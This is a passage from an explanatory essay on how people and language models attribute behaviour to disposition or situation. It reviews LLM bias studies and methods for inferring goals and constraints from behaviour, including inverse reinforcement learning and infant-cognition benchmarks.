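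An experiment on a different bias suggests that this could happen. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered it a series of gambles. After an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o's choices implied a ratio of 1.79. After one reporting a ratio of 1.07, its ratio was 1.04, and with no abstract it was 1.09. Qwen 2.5's ratio moved much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. The prompt told both models to use only the information provided, so they were partly following instructions. The abstracts were also in the prompt, and text that appeared only once in a model's training data may have much less influence.

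### One failure, two roles

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the asymmetry directly in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failed tasks in ten areas, such as coding, translation and customer service. In half of the records, an AI agent works for a human user, and in the other half, one AI agent plans and another carries out the plan. They instructed GPT-5.1 to leave the cause of each failure open. In one record, an agent is asked to clean up some code and deletes the unused parts. The request was vague, but the agent could also have asked what it meant.

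Each model judged every record twice. One prompt said that the model was the agent in the record, and the other said that it was reviewing a different agent's work. Both times the model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one, such as unclear instructions. The asymmetry predicts an external verdict from the actor and an internal one from the observer. These are the results as percentages of records:

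| Model | Predicted flip | Reverse flip | Internal in both roles | External in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human and agent** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 5 |
| **Two agents** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
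| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 28 | 43 |

The predicted flip occurred in 5% to 31% of records and the reverse flip in 1% to 10%. A model that answered at random in both roles would produce each flip a quarter of the time. Most of these models produced the predicted flip at about that rate, so the reverse rate is needed to distinguish their behavior from random answering.

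Li and colleagues do not report how often a model changes its verdict when it judges the same record twice in the same role, so we can't tell how much of the flipping is noise. But noise alone would make the two columns roughly equal, so their imbalance is good evidence that the role matters. Only GPT-5.1's split of 5 to 1 could easily be due to chance. Subtracting one column from the other gives the average effect, a rise of between 4 and 26 percentage points in the share of internal verdicts when a model moves from actor to observer. GPT-5 blamed the agent in 73% of the human–agent records as actor and in 94% as observer.

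GPT-5.1 also stands out for blaming the agent in both roles in 94% of the human–agent records. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that more advanced models favour the human user, but blaming the agent may be correct. Their instructions for writing these records asked for a user who leaves out something that would seem obvious to a human and an agent that misses it, which a reader could fairly call the agent's fault.

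A model that almost always gives the same verdict can rarely flip, so the 94% also makes it hard to accept Li and colleagues' view that GPT-5.1 rarely flipped because it is more capable. On the records with two agents, where its verdicts were more evenly divided, GPT-5.1 produced the predicted flip as often as GPT-5 did.

### How human the asymmetry is

Li and colleagues describe the flips as a human-like bias. They call the asymmetry well established in people and cite Malle's meta-analysis, which supports it mainly for negative events. Every record in this test is a failure, so the models' verdicts fit what people do when things go wrong, but a self-serving bias would explain them as well as a general actor–observer asymmetry. Records of success would distinguish the two, because an actor would attribute successes to the situation under the general asymmetry but take credit for them under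 a self-serving bias.

An older test of 20 models weakly supports the second answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) placed models in business scenarios and scored 30 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where a model that answers at random scores about 0. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for what they call the fundamental attribution error, though their test compares an actor's answers with an observer's and so is closer to a test of actor–observer asymmetry. GPT-4o scored 0.59 for self-serving bias.

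The differences in knowledge and attention that Jones and Nisbett proposed for people cannot explain the models' flips either. A language model did none of the things the record describes, and it reads the same record in both roles, so only the role in the prompt changes.

For the human–agent records, the observer's prompt makes the model a quality reviewer, whose job is to find faults in an agent's work. The model may find more faults simply because it was given that job. Li and colleagues could have tested this by adding an observer with no job, such as someone who happens to read the record.

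An internal verdict also doesn't attribute a disposition to the agent. An agent that failed to ask a question once may not be careless in general, and nobody asked the models whether it was. The flips are therefore evidence about how models assign blame for a single failure, but they don't test for correspondence bias. They also come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Training a model to check the evidence

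If a failure has a single cause but the verdict changes with the role, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Li and colleagues built a second set of tasks where the cause is known and used them to train a model called ReTAS.

The tasks came from two public collections: FinQA, which contains questions about financial reports, and Spider, which requires writing database queries. A program first retrieved evidence for each question, and a language model then tried to answer from that evidence. The researchers labelled the cause external if the evidence lacked something essential, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. Correct answers got a third label.

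GPT-5.1 then wrote examples of reasoning in three steps, which Li and colleagues name after the thesis, antithesis and synthesis of dialectical philosophy. The thesis is the reaction the role suggests, such as an executor's complaint that the material is incomplete. The antithesis checks that reaction against the evidence. The synthesis identifies the cause and the next step, such as searching again or revising the answer. For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote one example from a defensive executor and one from a critical reviewer, and both had to arrive at the labelled cause.

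A small model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate these examples. Then it practised by reinforcement learning, producing eight attempts at a time. Each attempt earned 1 point for the three-step format, 2 for the right cause and 4 for the right final answer. The figures below are percentages, and the flips are the predicted ones only:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA: right cause | FinQA: flips | Spider: right cause | Spider: flips |
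|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no other help | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompt asks for the three steps | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
| Imitation training only | 67.7 | 12.4 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| Full training (ReTAS) | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |

The gain on FinQA is substantial. Always choosing the most common label would be correct in 42% of the test cases, far below the 71.2% achieved. ReTAS also gave better final answers than the untrained model on both datasets.

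The Spider result is weaker than it looks. In about 65% of the Spider test cases, the answer is labeled correct. If the accuracy figure covers all the cases, a program that always reported no failure would be more accurate than ReTAS. On Spider, reinforcement learning also added almost no improvement over imitation training alone. Counting changes of every kind, ReTAS still gave different verdicts in the two roles in 21.9% of the Spider cases and 12.4% of the FinQA cases.

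The untrained model flipped partly because the prompts in this comparison told it to be either a defensive executor or a critical observer. Training it to put the evidence ahead of such a role is still useful. The improvement carried over to the ambiguous records, where the predicted flip between two agents fell from 29% to 11%. On the human–agent records, ReTAS blamed the agent less often than the other models did. Li and colleagues consider this fairer, but those records have no known cause to check it against.

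ReTAS learned to look for situational causes that it can find by reading. An assistant can detect from the text that a question about 2019 comes with a table for 2018. The three steps would not have helped it with the driver, though, because nobody mentioned the barrier on High Street.

### A preference that the amounts explain

Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models all the relevant facts about the situation. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one but are treated differently by people. In one study, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and made three similar choices. They gave up money to get Tenits, so they must have liked Tenits better. In the next study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. The larger amount alone could explain every one of these choices. The researchers swapped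 the two currencies in half of the sessions.

The models then stated their own choice between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Each study ran 400 sessions, split evenly between the two models. Both models took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people had chosen, even when the amounts explained those choices. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations. For the study in which people gave up money, Yechiam and Tarabeih report it as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. They read GPT-4o's written answers and found that it had inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every session.

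They call this inference illogical, which goes too far for the same reason as with the Castro essays. Anyone who takes 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas can't value a Tana at more than about 1.5% above a Tenit. The choice therefore rules out any stronger preference for Tanas but is consistent with any preference for Tenits. Suppose that before seeing any choices, an observer thinks people could favour either currency, with the premium normally distributed around zero and a standard deviation of 10%. After the four choices, the observer should be 90% confident that people prefer Tenits.

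The similarity between the two studies' results is the better evidence of a mistake. On the same assumptions, a sound observer would infer an average premium of about 14% when people gave up money for Tenits, but only 7% when they took the larger amount. The models' own preferences should have been weaker in the second case, but they weren't. Nalipay's readers similarly inferred as much from an assigned essay as from a freely chosen one.

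The wording of the prompt may have caused some of this. The prompt described people as having been found to "prefer" the larger sum, so a model that repeated the verb without reading the numbers closely would report a preference. The experiment also measured the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how they judged other people. Both models date from 2024, and replacing "prefer" with "took" in the prompt would be an easy test for newer ones.

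### The same outcome under different names

An observer's prior can also depend on who the actor is. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Talent or Luck* with about 140,000 prompts built from 400 templates. In a typical prompt, Wei, who is Chinese, wins a national maths competition, and the model is asked whether the reason was effort, ability, an easy task or good luck. Other prompts describe failures. The names and descriptions varied by gender, race, religion and nationality, and the prompts covered ten areas of life, such as education, sport and health care. The main models were Aya Expanse 8B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.3 70B.

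The score is the total probability the model gives to effort and ability minus the total it gives to difficulty and luck. A model that gives effort 50%, ability 20%, difficulty 20% and luck 10% scores 0.4. Aya mostly chose difficulty and luck, whatever the outcome. The two larger models relied most on effort.

Raj and colleagues conclude that the models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and they explained the outcomes of both White and Black men mostly by external causes. When a prompt described two people with the same outcome, all three models moved towards internal explanations of failure. Aya and Llama also moved towards internal explanations of success, but Qwen moved towards explaining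 success by luck and easy tasks.

In a third set of prompts, an observer in the story gives an opinion about why the actor succeeded or failed before the model gives its own. Adding the observer's identity shifted the model's explanation further. These prompts test whether a model follows someone else's opinion, which has little to do with the actor–observer asymmetry despite the similar name.

These prompts contain no information about the task, so a model has nothing to discount. Whether it attributes Wei's win to talent or luck depends on its priors, and a difference between names reveals a difference in those priors. That is a real problem if a model helps to assess students or job applicants, but it is different from correspondence bias. The score also combines effort and ability, although only ability is a lasting property. Attributing the win to hard work for this competition implies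 little about what Wei is like in general.

### Similar judgments, different motives

If models copied human observers, they should attribute roughly the same motives to an act as people do. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two samples of 125 and 742 people. They gave both the models and the people a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

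The people and the models then rated Dr Bauer's character and four possible motives on scales from 1 to 6. Each model gave 800 responses for comparison with each human sample, answering as people of different ages and genders. The table shows how much the ratings rose or fell when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
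|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Harming a colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models both treated reporting the fraud as a sign of a sense of duty and a better character. People saw no more desire to help others when Dr Bauer spoke up than when Dr Bauer kept quiet, and they saw somewhat more hostility. Every model, however, treated speaking up as a sign of a wish to help, and most attributed little or no extra hostility to Dr Bauer. People who suspected hostility also thought less of Dr Bauer's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

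The character ratings alone would not have revealed any of this. In the comparison with the smaller sample, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with the human averages at 0.90 to 0.95.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so neither the people's answers nor the models' can be called correct. But the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the inheritance hypothesis, in which a model answers as the average person would. The models may have learned from journalists and campaigners, who probably write about whistleblowers more warmly than colleagues talk about them. Later training by their developers may also have made the models more generous about people's motives. Wu and Dreher mention both explanations, but their data can't separate the two. They tested a single scenario and did not preregister their analyses.

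### People who act under orders

A larger study, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), asked 32 models how much responsibility and blame people deserve when something goes wrong. Its stories include several orders, the kind of constraint that the Castro essays involved. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and picks that one anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

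Two experts in social psychology independently answered the same questions, and Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58% of the time on average. Yu and colleagues also tested other models from 2026, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the strongest ones available at the end of that year.

The models did worse when the people in a story stood in a hierarchy. Yu and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the people in a story by responsibility with the experts' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Grok-4.3 scored 0.67 for people with no authority over one another and 0.32 for chains of command. The other eight closed models showed a similar drop. But the models also did badly on stories about parents, supervisors and others who answer for someone else's conduct, so the problem may not be specific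 to orders. The scores also don't show the direction of the errors. A model with correspondence bias would blame the obedient soldier too much, but a model that excused the soldier completely could score just as low.

Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect from this activity whether the person in the story had acted freely, had known the risk, and so on. Then they altered the activity to see whether the verdict changed. In all five models, strengthening the signal that the person had acted freely, in at least some of the middle layers, raised the responsibility or blame that the model assigned. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether the person was constrained, and this information can affect the verdict.

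This kind of evidence could help researchers tell failures apart. Gilbert and colleagues needed a memory test to show that their distracted students knew the topics. With a language model, researchers can check directly whether information about an order is present and measure how much it changes the verdict. Yu and colleagues have shown that this information can change the verdict, but not whether the effect is large enough.

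To account properly for an order's influence on someone's behavior, an observer has to ask what other people would have done in the same position. Some evidence suggests that language models neglect such comparisons. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave three models a task in which several agents work together. The models assigned responsibility based on what each agent had contributed rather than what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

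### The essay experiment with a model as the reader

None of these studies repeats the Castro experiment with a language model as the reader. One comes close, but the model is the writer. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) reports that psychologists had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, either on an assigned side or with an apparent choice. The model's stated opinion of Putin then moved towards the position it had written for, and moved further when it seemed to have had a choice. This result concerns the model's own stated attitude, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o would conclude about a student who was assigned the same essay.

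The missing experiment would be easy to run. A model would read chosen and assigned essays and estimate each writer's attitude, repeating the task many times so that researchers could distinguish bias from random variation. It would also estimate how many people who oppose an essay's position would write such an essay if a teacher told them to, as Morris and Larrick asked their participants to do. From that second estimate, the researchers could calculate how much the model should infer from an assigned essay and compare this with what it did infer. They would need an unfamiliar topic and a new cover story, because any large model's training data probably includes accounts of Jones and Harris's experiment. A model that recognises the experiment may give the textbook answer and ignore the essay.

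## Separating goals from constraints

When someone takes B, an observer can explain it by saying that the person wanted B, or that the person wanted A and couldn't have it. Both explanations fit Anna's tea and the driver's turn onto the ring road. A program with the right choice set, or an accurate model of the actor's beliefs, can distinguish them. But often nobody can supply that information, so the observer has to infer both the goal and the constraint from behaviour.

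Statisticians call this an identification problem. If two explanations predict the same data, an observer can't tell them apart by collecting more of that data. The observer needs either a different kind of data or an assumption.

### Why every goal fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without assumptions the observer has far more than two explanations to choose from. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and limitations. If π is the person's behaviour in every circumstance, then

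p(R) = π

Suppose the observer knows the policy π perfectly and wants to find the reward function R. For any reward function, at least one planner produces π, namely the planner that ignores the reward and always follows π. So the behaviour alone doesn't restrict R.

Take a version of Anna who always makes tea. Here are three explanations that predict every cup correctly:

- She values making tea, and always does what she values most.
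- She values avoiding tea, and always does what she values least.
- She values nothing, and makes tea by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual advice, to prefer the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Explanations like the three above need little more code than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation that generates the behaviour can be much shorter than that. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or for wine.

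This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also have an argument that doesn't depend on it. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the code. So for every realistic account of a person, there is another about as simple in which the person wants the exact opposite.

Watching Anna in more places wouldn't expose the twin, because someone who always does what she values least would also do so in a café. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people's choices are noisily rational. Asking Anna doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows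 what she wants.

They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. But this agreement has limits, and they cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody tries to infer goals without assumptions. But a program's designers have to choose those assumptions themselves, because the data can't determine them. If they assume that people usually take what they prefer from the options they know about, the twin is ruled out. The observer then has to determine whether the preferred option was available, which the right observations can show.

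### Kelley's three questions

Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find the cause of an act by looking at what varies along with it. Suppose Anna drinks tea at the office. Kelley's observer would ask three questions:

- Consensus: do other people do the same there?
- Distinctiveness: does Anna do it only there?
- Consistency: does she do it there every time?

The pattern of answers points to a cause:

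| What the observer finds | Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues drink coffee at the office, and Anna drinks tea everywhere | Low | Low | High | Anna prefers tea |
| Colleagues drink tea at the office too, and Anna drinks coffee elsewhere | High | High | High | The office has no coffee |
| Colleagues drink coffee at the office, and so does Anna on other days | Low | High | Low | Something happened today, such as the coffee running out before she arrived |

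Readers of the Castro essays could not have answered any of these questions from a single essay, written by one person on one occasion. They had to rely on general beliefs about how students respond to instructions.

Observing the same situation more often only gives a better estimate of how consistent the behaviour is. Suppose an observer sees Anna only in the office kitchen and starts with even odds on whether she prefers tea or coffee. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that this kitchen never has coffee, and that Anna takes her favourite drink 90% of the time when both are available. After seeing her drink ten cups of tea, the observer should be 81% confident that she prefers tea. After a hundred, that confidence should be back to 50%. Anna would almost certainly have had a coffee by then if she had a choice, so the observer should conclude that the kitchen has no coffee and that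 her tea drinking there is not evidence of what she prefers.

If, after the first ten cups, the observer sees her order coffee once in a café that serves both drinks, the probability that she prefers tea falls from 81% to 31%. The observer learns more from that one cup than from another ninety in the office because her two possible preferences predict different behaviour in the café.

The scheme fails in two cases. If a doctor has told Anna to avoid coffee, she will drink tea everywhere while her colleagues drink coffee, so her constraint will look like a preference. And if everyone at the office happens to prefer tea, high consensus will make a shared taste look like a shortage of coffee. Later false-consensus experiments also showed that people don't always use consensus well.

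### Adding constraints one at a time

Inverse reinforcement learning normally treats the constraints as known and infers the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead treats the reward as known and infers the constraints, meaning places, actions or features of the environment that the actor had to avoid.

They use the choice formula with whole paths as the options, so a constraint deletes the paths it forbids from the sum in the denominator. The program then works as follows:

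1. Calculate how likely each path would be with no extra constraints.
2. Find the single constraint that would rule out the largest share of the expected paths without ruling out any path that someone took.
3. Add it, recalculate, and repeat.
4. Stop when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths.

Ruling out paths that nobody took makes the denominator smaller, so the observed paths become more probable.

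Suppose the program knows that the driver is going to the hospital and assumes that the driver only wants a short trip. The trip is 4 km by High Street, 6 km by the ring road or 14 km by the country lane. The driver always takes the ring road.

| Constraint the program considers | Probability of the ring road |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Country lane shut | 12% |
| High Street shut | 99.97% |

The program infers that High Street is shut. Adding the lane would raise the probability only from 99.97% to 100%, so the program stops. Like Hong and colleagues, Scobee and Sastry measure the improvement by the fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Closing High Street reduces the divergence by 2.13, and closing the lane reduces it by a further 0.0003. The threshold in their main experiments was 0.1.

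Without such a limit the method would be useless, because the best-fitting constraints would always forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Choosing constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set always rules out at least 63% as much of the expected behaviour as the best set of the same size.

The method can infer a constraint from too little evidence. It starts by treating all constraints as equally likely, and its stopping rule depends on the proportions of different paths, not on the number of trips. After a single trip by the ring road, it would therefore conclude that High Street is shut. An observer who began with a 10% chance that the road was shut would put it at 48% after one trip and 89% after two. The method also infers only constraints that every observed path respects, so if the police let one resident drive past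 the barrier, it can no longer infer that the road is shut.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the program on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 paths. It found most of the constraints, but not a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so paths would rarely have gone that way even without the ban, and the lack of such moves gave the program little evidence that the ban existed.

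They then tested the program on sixteen volunteers, who walked from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor between the two points. The program divided the floor into squares one foot wide and searched for those that people had to avoid.

It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares but marked enough to make walking through the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked more false constraints.

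The reward function came from walks recorded when the floor was clear. I think this matters more to the result than anything in the algorithm. Those walks showed how people move when nothing is in the way, so the program could attribute the change in their paths to the obstacle. It started with an answer to Kelley's question about distinctiveness. Observers of everyday behaviour seldom have such a comparison.

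### Preferences mistaken for constraints

Suppose High Street is open, but the driver hates its traffic lights so much that driving down it feels 4 km longer than it is. She will take the ring road on about 88% of trips. If the program sees a few of those trips and assumes she cares only about distance, it will infer that High Street is shut.

This is the reverse of goal misattribution. The program has attributed a preference to a constraint, much as Strickland's participants gave a supervisor too much credit for an employee's honest work. The cause is similar, since the program has fixed one of two unknowns at the wrong value and must adjust the other to compensate. This error could also do harm, for example if a program wrongly inferred that High Street was shut and sent an ambulance the long way round.

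The line between the two is especially thin for soft constraints, which people can break at a cost. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, represent a soft constraint as a penalty and subtract it from the known reward:

reward with constraints = known reward − penalties

In their tests, an ordinary step subtracts 4 points and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. The formula treats a rule and a strong dislike the same way. A driver might avoid High Street because it has a toll or because she hates its traffic lights, and if either mattered to her as much as 4 km of extra driving, her trips would look the same. Whatever the known reward leaves unexplained counts as a constraint only if we assume that this reward already includes everything she cares about.

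Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give the program another kind of evidence. People sort examples of behaviour into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and can indicate how far apart the groups are. This helps the program distinguish a serious violation from a minor one, which the paths alone may not reveal. But the program must still be given the ordinary reward in advance.

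Newer work mostly keeps that assumption. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, train a program to predict the results of a robot's actions. The program then generates small changes to a successful path that would have earned more reward. If the expert who controlled the robot passed up such a change, the program counts that as evidence of a constraint. The method also assumes that the expert stops exactly where a constraint begins to bind. For example, if a robot would earn more by moving further left but always stops at the same line, there is probably a barrier at that line.

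In simulated robot control, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and it did so without any examples of robots breaking the rules. That is an advantage when breaking a rule means hitting someone. But in the main version of the method, the program is given the reward. If it wrongly predicts which paths the expert would have preferred, it infers constraints that don't exist from the imagined improvements.

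Even with a known reward, several sets of constraints may explain the same behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that methods for inferring constraints usually look for the smallest set that makes the behaviour most likely. This appeal to Occam's razor works better here than it did for Armstrong and Mindermann because the reward and the planner are already fixed.

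A better remedy is to watch people pursue different goals under the same constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method that does this, with a known reward for each task. If drivers heading to the hospital, the station and the school all avoid High Street when it would be their shortest route, a road closure becomes a more plausible explanation than each group separately disliking the street.

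### Inferring goals and constraints together

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the reward is known. They assume instead that people have different preferences but face the same hard constraints. Their program, MOCI, sorts the observed paths into groups, estimates a reward function for each group, and looks for shared constraints among the places nobody visited. The result of each step affects the others, so the program repeats the steps.

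The reasoning resembles Kelley's use of consensus. In the main example, simulated walkers cross a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten paths come from walkers who like grass and ten from walkers who like rocks, but the program receives the paths without these labels. If only the grass-lovers avoid a square, their taste could explain it. A square that both groups avoid, even though it would have suited at least one of them, is more likely to be a barrier.

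MOCI identified the water as a barrier and worked out that one group liked grass and the other liked rocks. It also marked several ordinary squares as barriers because nobody had walked on them. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the program will mistake a square that people simply disliked for a wall. Kelley's scheme has the same weakness when everyone at the office prefers tea.

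On a 5-by-5 grid, the average squared error in MOCI's constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. It would be natural to credit this to the separate groups, but another test suggests otherwise. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on mixed sets of paths 50 times with two groups, and again with everyone in one group:

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 86% | 87% |
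| Share of real constraints found | 94% | 96% |
| Average squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |

The two-group version did slightly better on every measure, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The version that treated the walkers as a single type found the constraints nearly as well. The experiment shows that a program can estimate preferences and constraints together on a small grid, but it gives only weak support to the idea that disagreement between people helps separate the two. The test had only two tastes and a few barriers, so it may have been too easy to show this benefit.

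MOCI also needs its designers to specify in advance how many types of people there are. It can't infer soft constraints, so it couldn't represent a toll on High Street.

### Hidden walls and blocked goals

Infants seem to infer constraints before they can talk. In a 2003 study by Gergely Csibra and colleagues, one-year-olds watched a figure jump on its way to a goal while a screen hid the ground beneath it. The infants apparently inferred that something behind the screen made the jump necessary. They knew the goal and assumed that the figure would take an efficient path, so an obstacle best explained the jump. Scobee and Sastry's program infers constraints in much the same way.

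*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned this experiment into one of four types of test for machines. A program watches an animated shape take a curved path to an object while a screen hides the middle of the path. When the screen falls, the expected version shows an obstacle that justifies the detour. The surprising version shows no obstacle, or one that the shape could have passed more easily, such as a low wall or a wall with a doorway. The program has to rate the surprising version as more surprising, and guessing would be right half the time.

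Individual adults got 92% of these comparisons right. Shu and colleagues tested two programs. BIPaCK works backwards from actions to goals with the help of a physics simulator, and ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns to predict movement from examples. These are their scores on the hidden obstacles:

| Training | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| All types of video | 90% | 89% |
| Other hidden-obstacle videos, but not the type in the test | 86% | 69% |
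| No hidden-obstacle videos | 87% | 73% |

With full training, both programs came close to people, but the network did much worse on unfamiliar types of video. BIPaCK had less to learn because its designers built in planning and physics. Both programs received exact object positions, which would be harder to get from real video.

The scores may also overstate how well the programs infer constraints. After the screen has fallen, each program predicts a path through the scene and compares it with the path the shape took. It can therefore succeed by checking whether the shape's path suits a visible obstacle. Csibra's infants presumably had to form an expectation about the obstacle while it was still hidden, or the empty space behind the screen would not have surprised them.

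*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests the other half of the problem, which is inferring what an actor wants when the barrier is visible. A shape chooses the same one of two objects eight times, then goes to the other. In one version, black barriers surround its favourite on all sides, and in the other both objects are within reach. A good observer should be surprised only when the favourite was within reach. Such an observer would not conclude from Anna's nine mornings without coffee that she had changed her mind about it.

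Infants understand some of what separating goals from constraints requires. In a 2013 study by Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon, 16-month-olds saw an actor facing two identical objects, one in a container with a lid and one in an open container. The infants expected the actor to reach for the object in the open container.

The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tried did only slightly better than chance on the blocked favourites. One of them often predicted that the shape would go to the object it couldn't reach. Even the slightly better-than-chance results are doubtful evidence of understanding. A program has to identify the favourite before it can recognise that someone has settled for second best, and none of the networks passed a simpler test of whether the shape had a favourite at all. In about 70% of those simpler trials, two of the networks predicted that the shape would go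 to whichever object was closer.

Both sets of scores date from 2021 and come from small, specialised programs, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

The infant research also bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. According to Gandhi and colleagues, infants form no expectations about a figure's later path if they have seen it take needless detours from the start. They seem to begin with an assumption about how actors plan and drop it for an actor who doesn't fit. In a test based on this finding, the two networks designed to process sequences scored 50% and 57%. They predicted efficient movement even for shapes that had never moved efficiently.

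### Reducing the bias in people

Adults can use information about situations, so researchers have looked for ways to make them use it more. One way is to do part of the work for them. In an experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues, 306 Americans judged two fund managers. One manager's fund had lost money in 2008 but beaten the market, while the other's had made money in 2010 but trailed it. The market is part of a manager's situation, so the fund that lost money was more impressive.

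Before this, participants completed the Neglect of External Demands scale, a ten-item questionnaire that measures how prone someone is to correspondence bias. Half then read the returns of the funds and the market. The other half saw the same figures in a table that also gave the difference between the fund and market returns. The numbers below show how much higher participants rated the better manager on a five-point scale. A negative number means they rated the worse manager higher.

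| | Figures only | Table with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Less prone to the bias | +0.79 | +0.86 |
| More prone to the bias | −0.88 | +0.30 |

The table made little difference to people who were already allowing for the market. Those more prone to the bias stopped favouring the wrong manager, although their slight preference for the right one was not statistically significant. They had all the necessary figures in both conditions, so the table helped by doing the subtraction for them. There is no reason to think they would subtract the market themselves next time. That may not matter to people who design reports or school league tables, since they can always include the comparison.

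The approach also requires knowing what to subtract. A market index measures every fund manager's situation in the same units as their results, but no such index exists for a teacher's order or a parent's threat.

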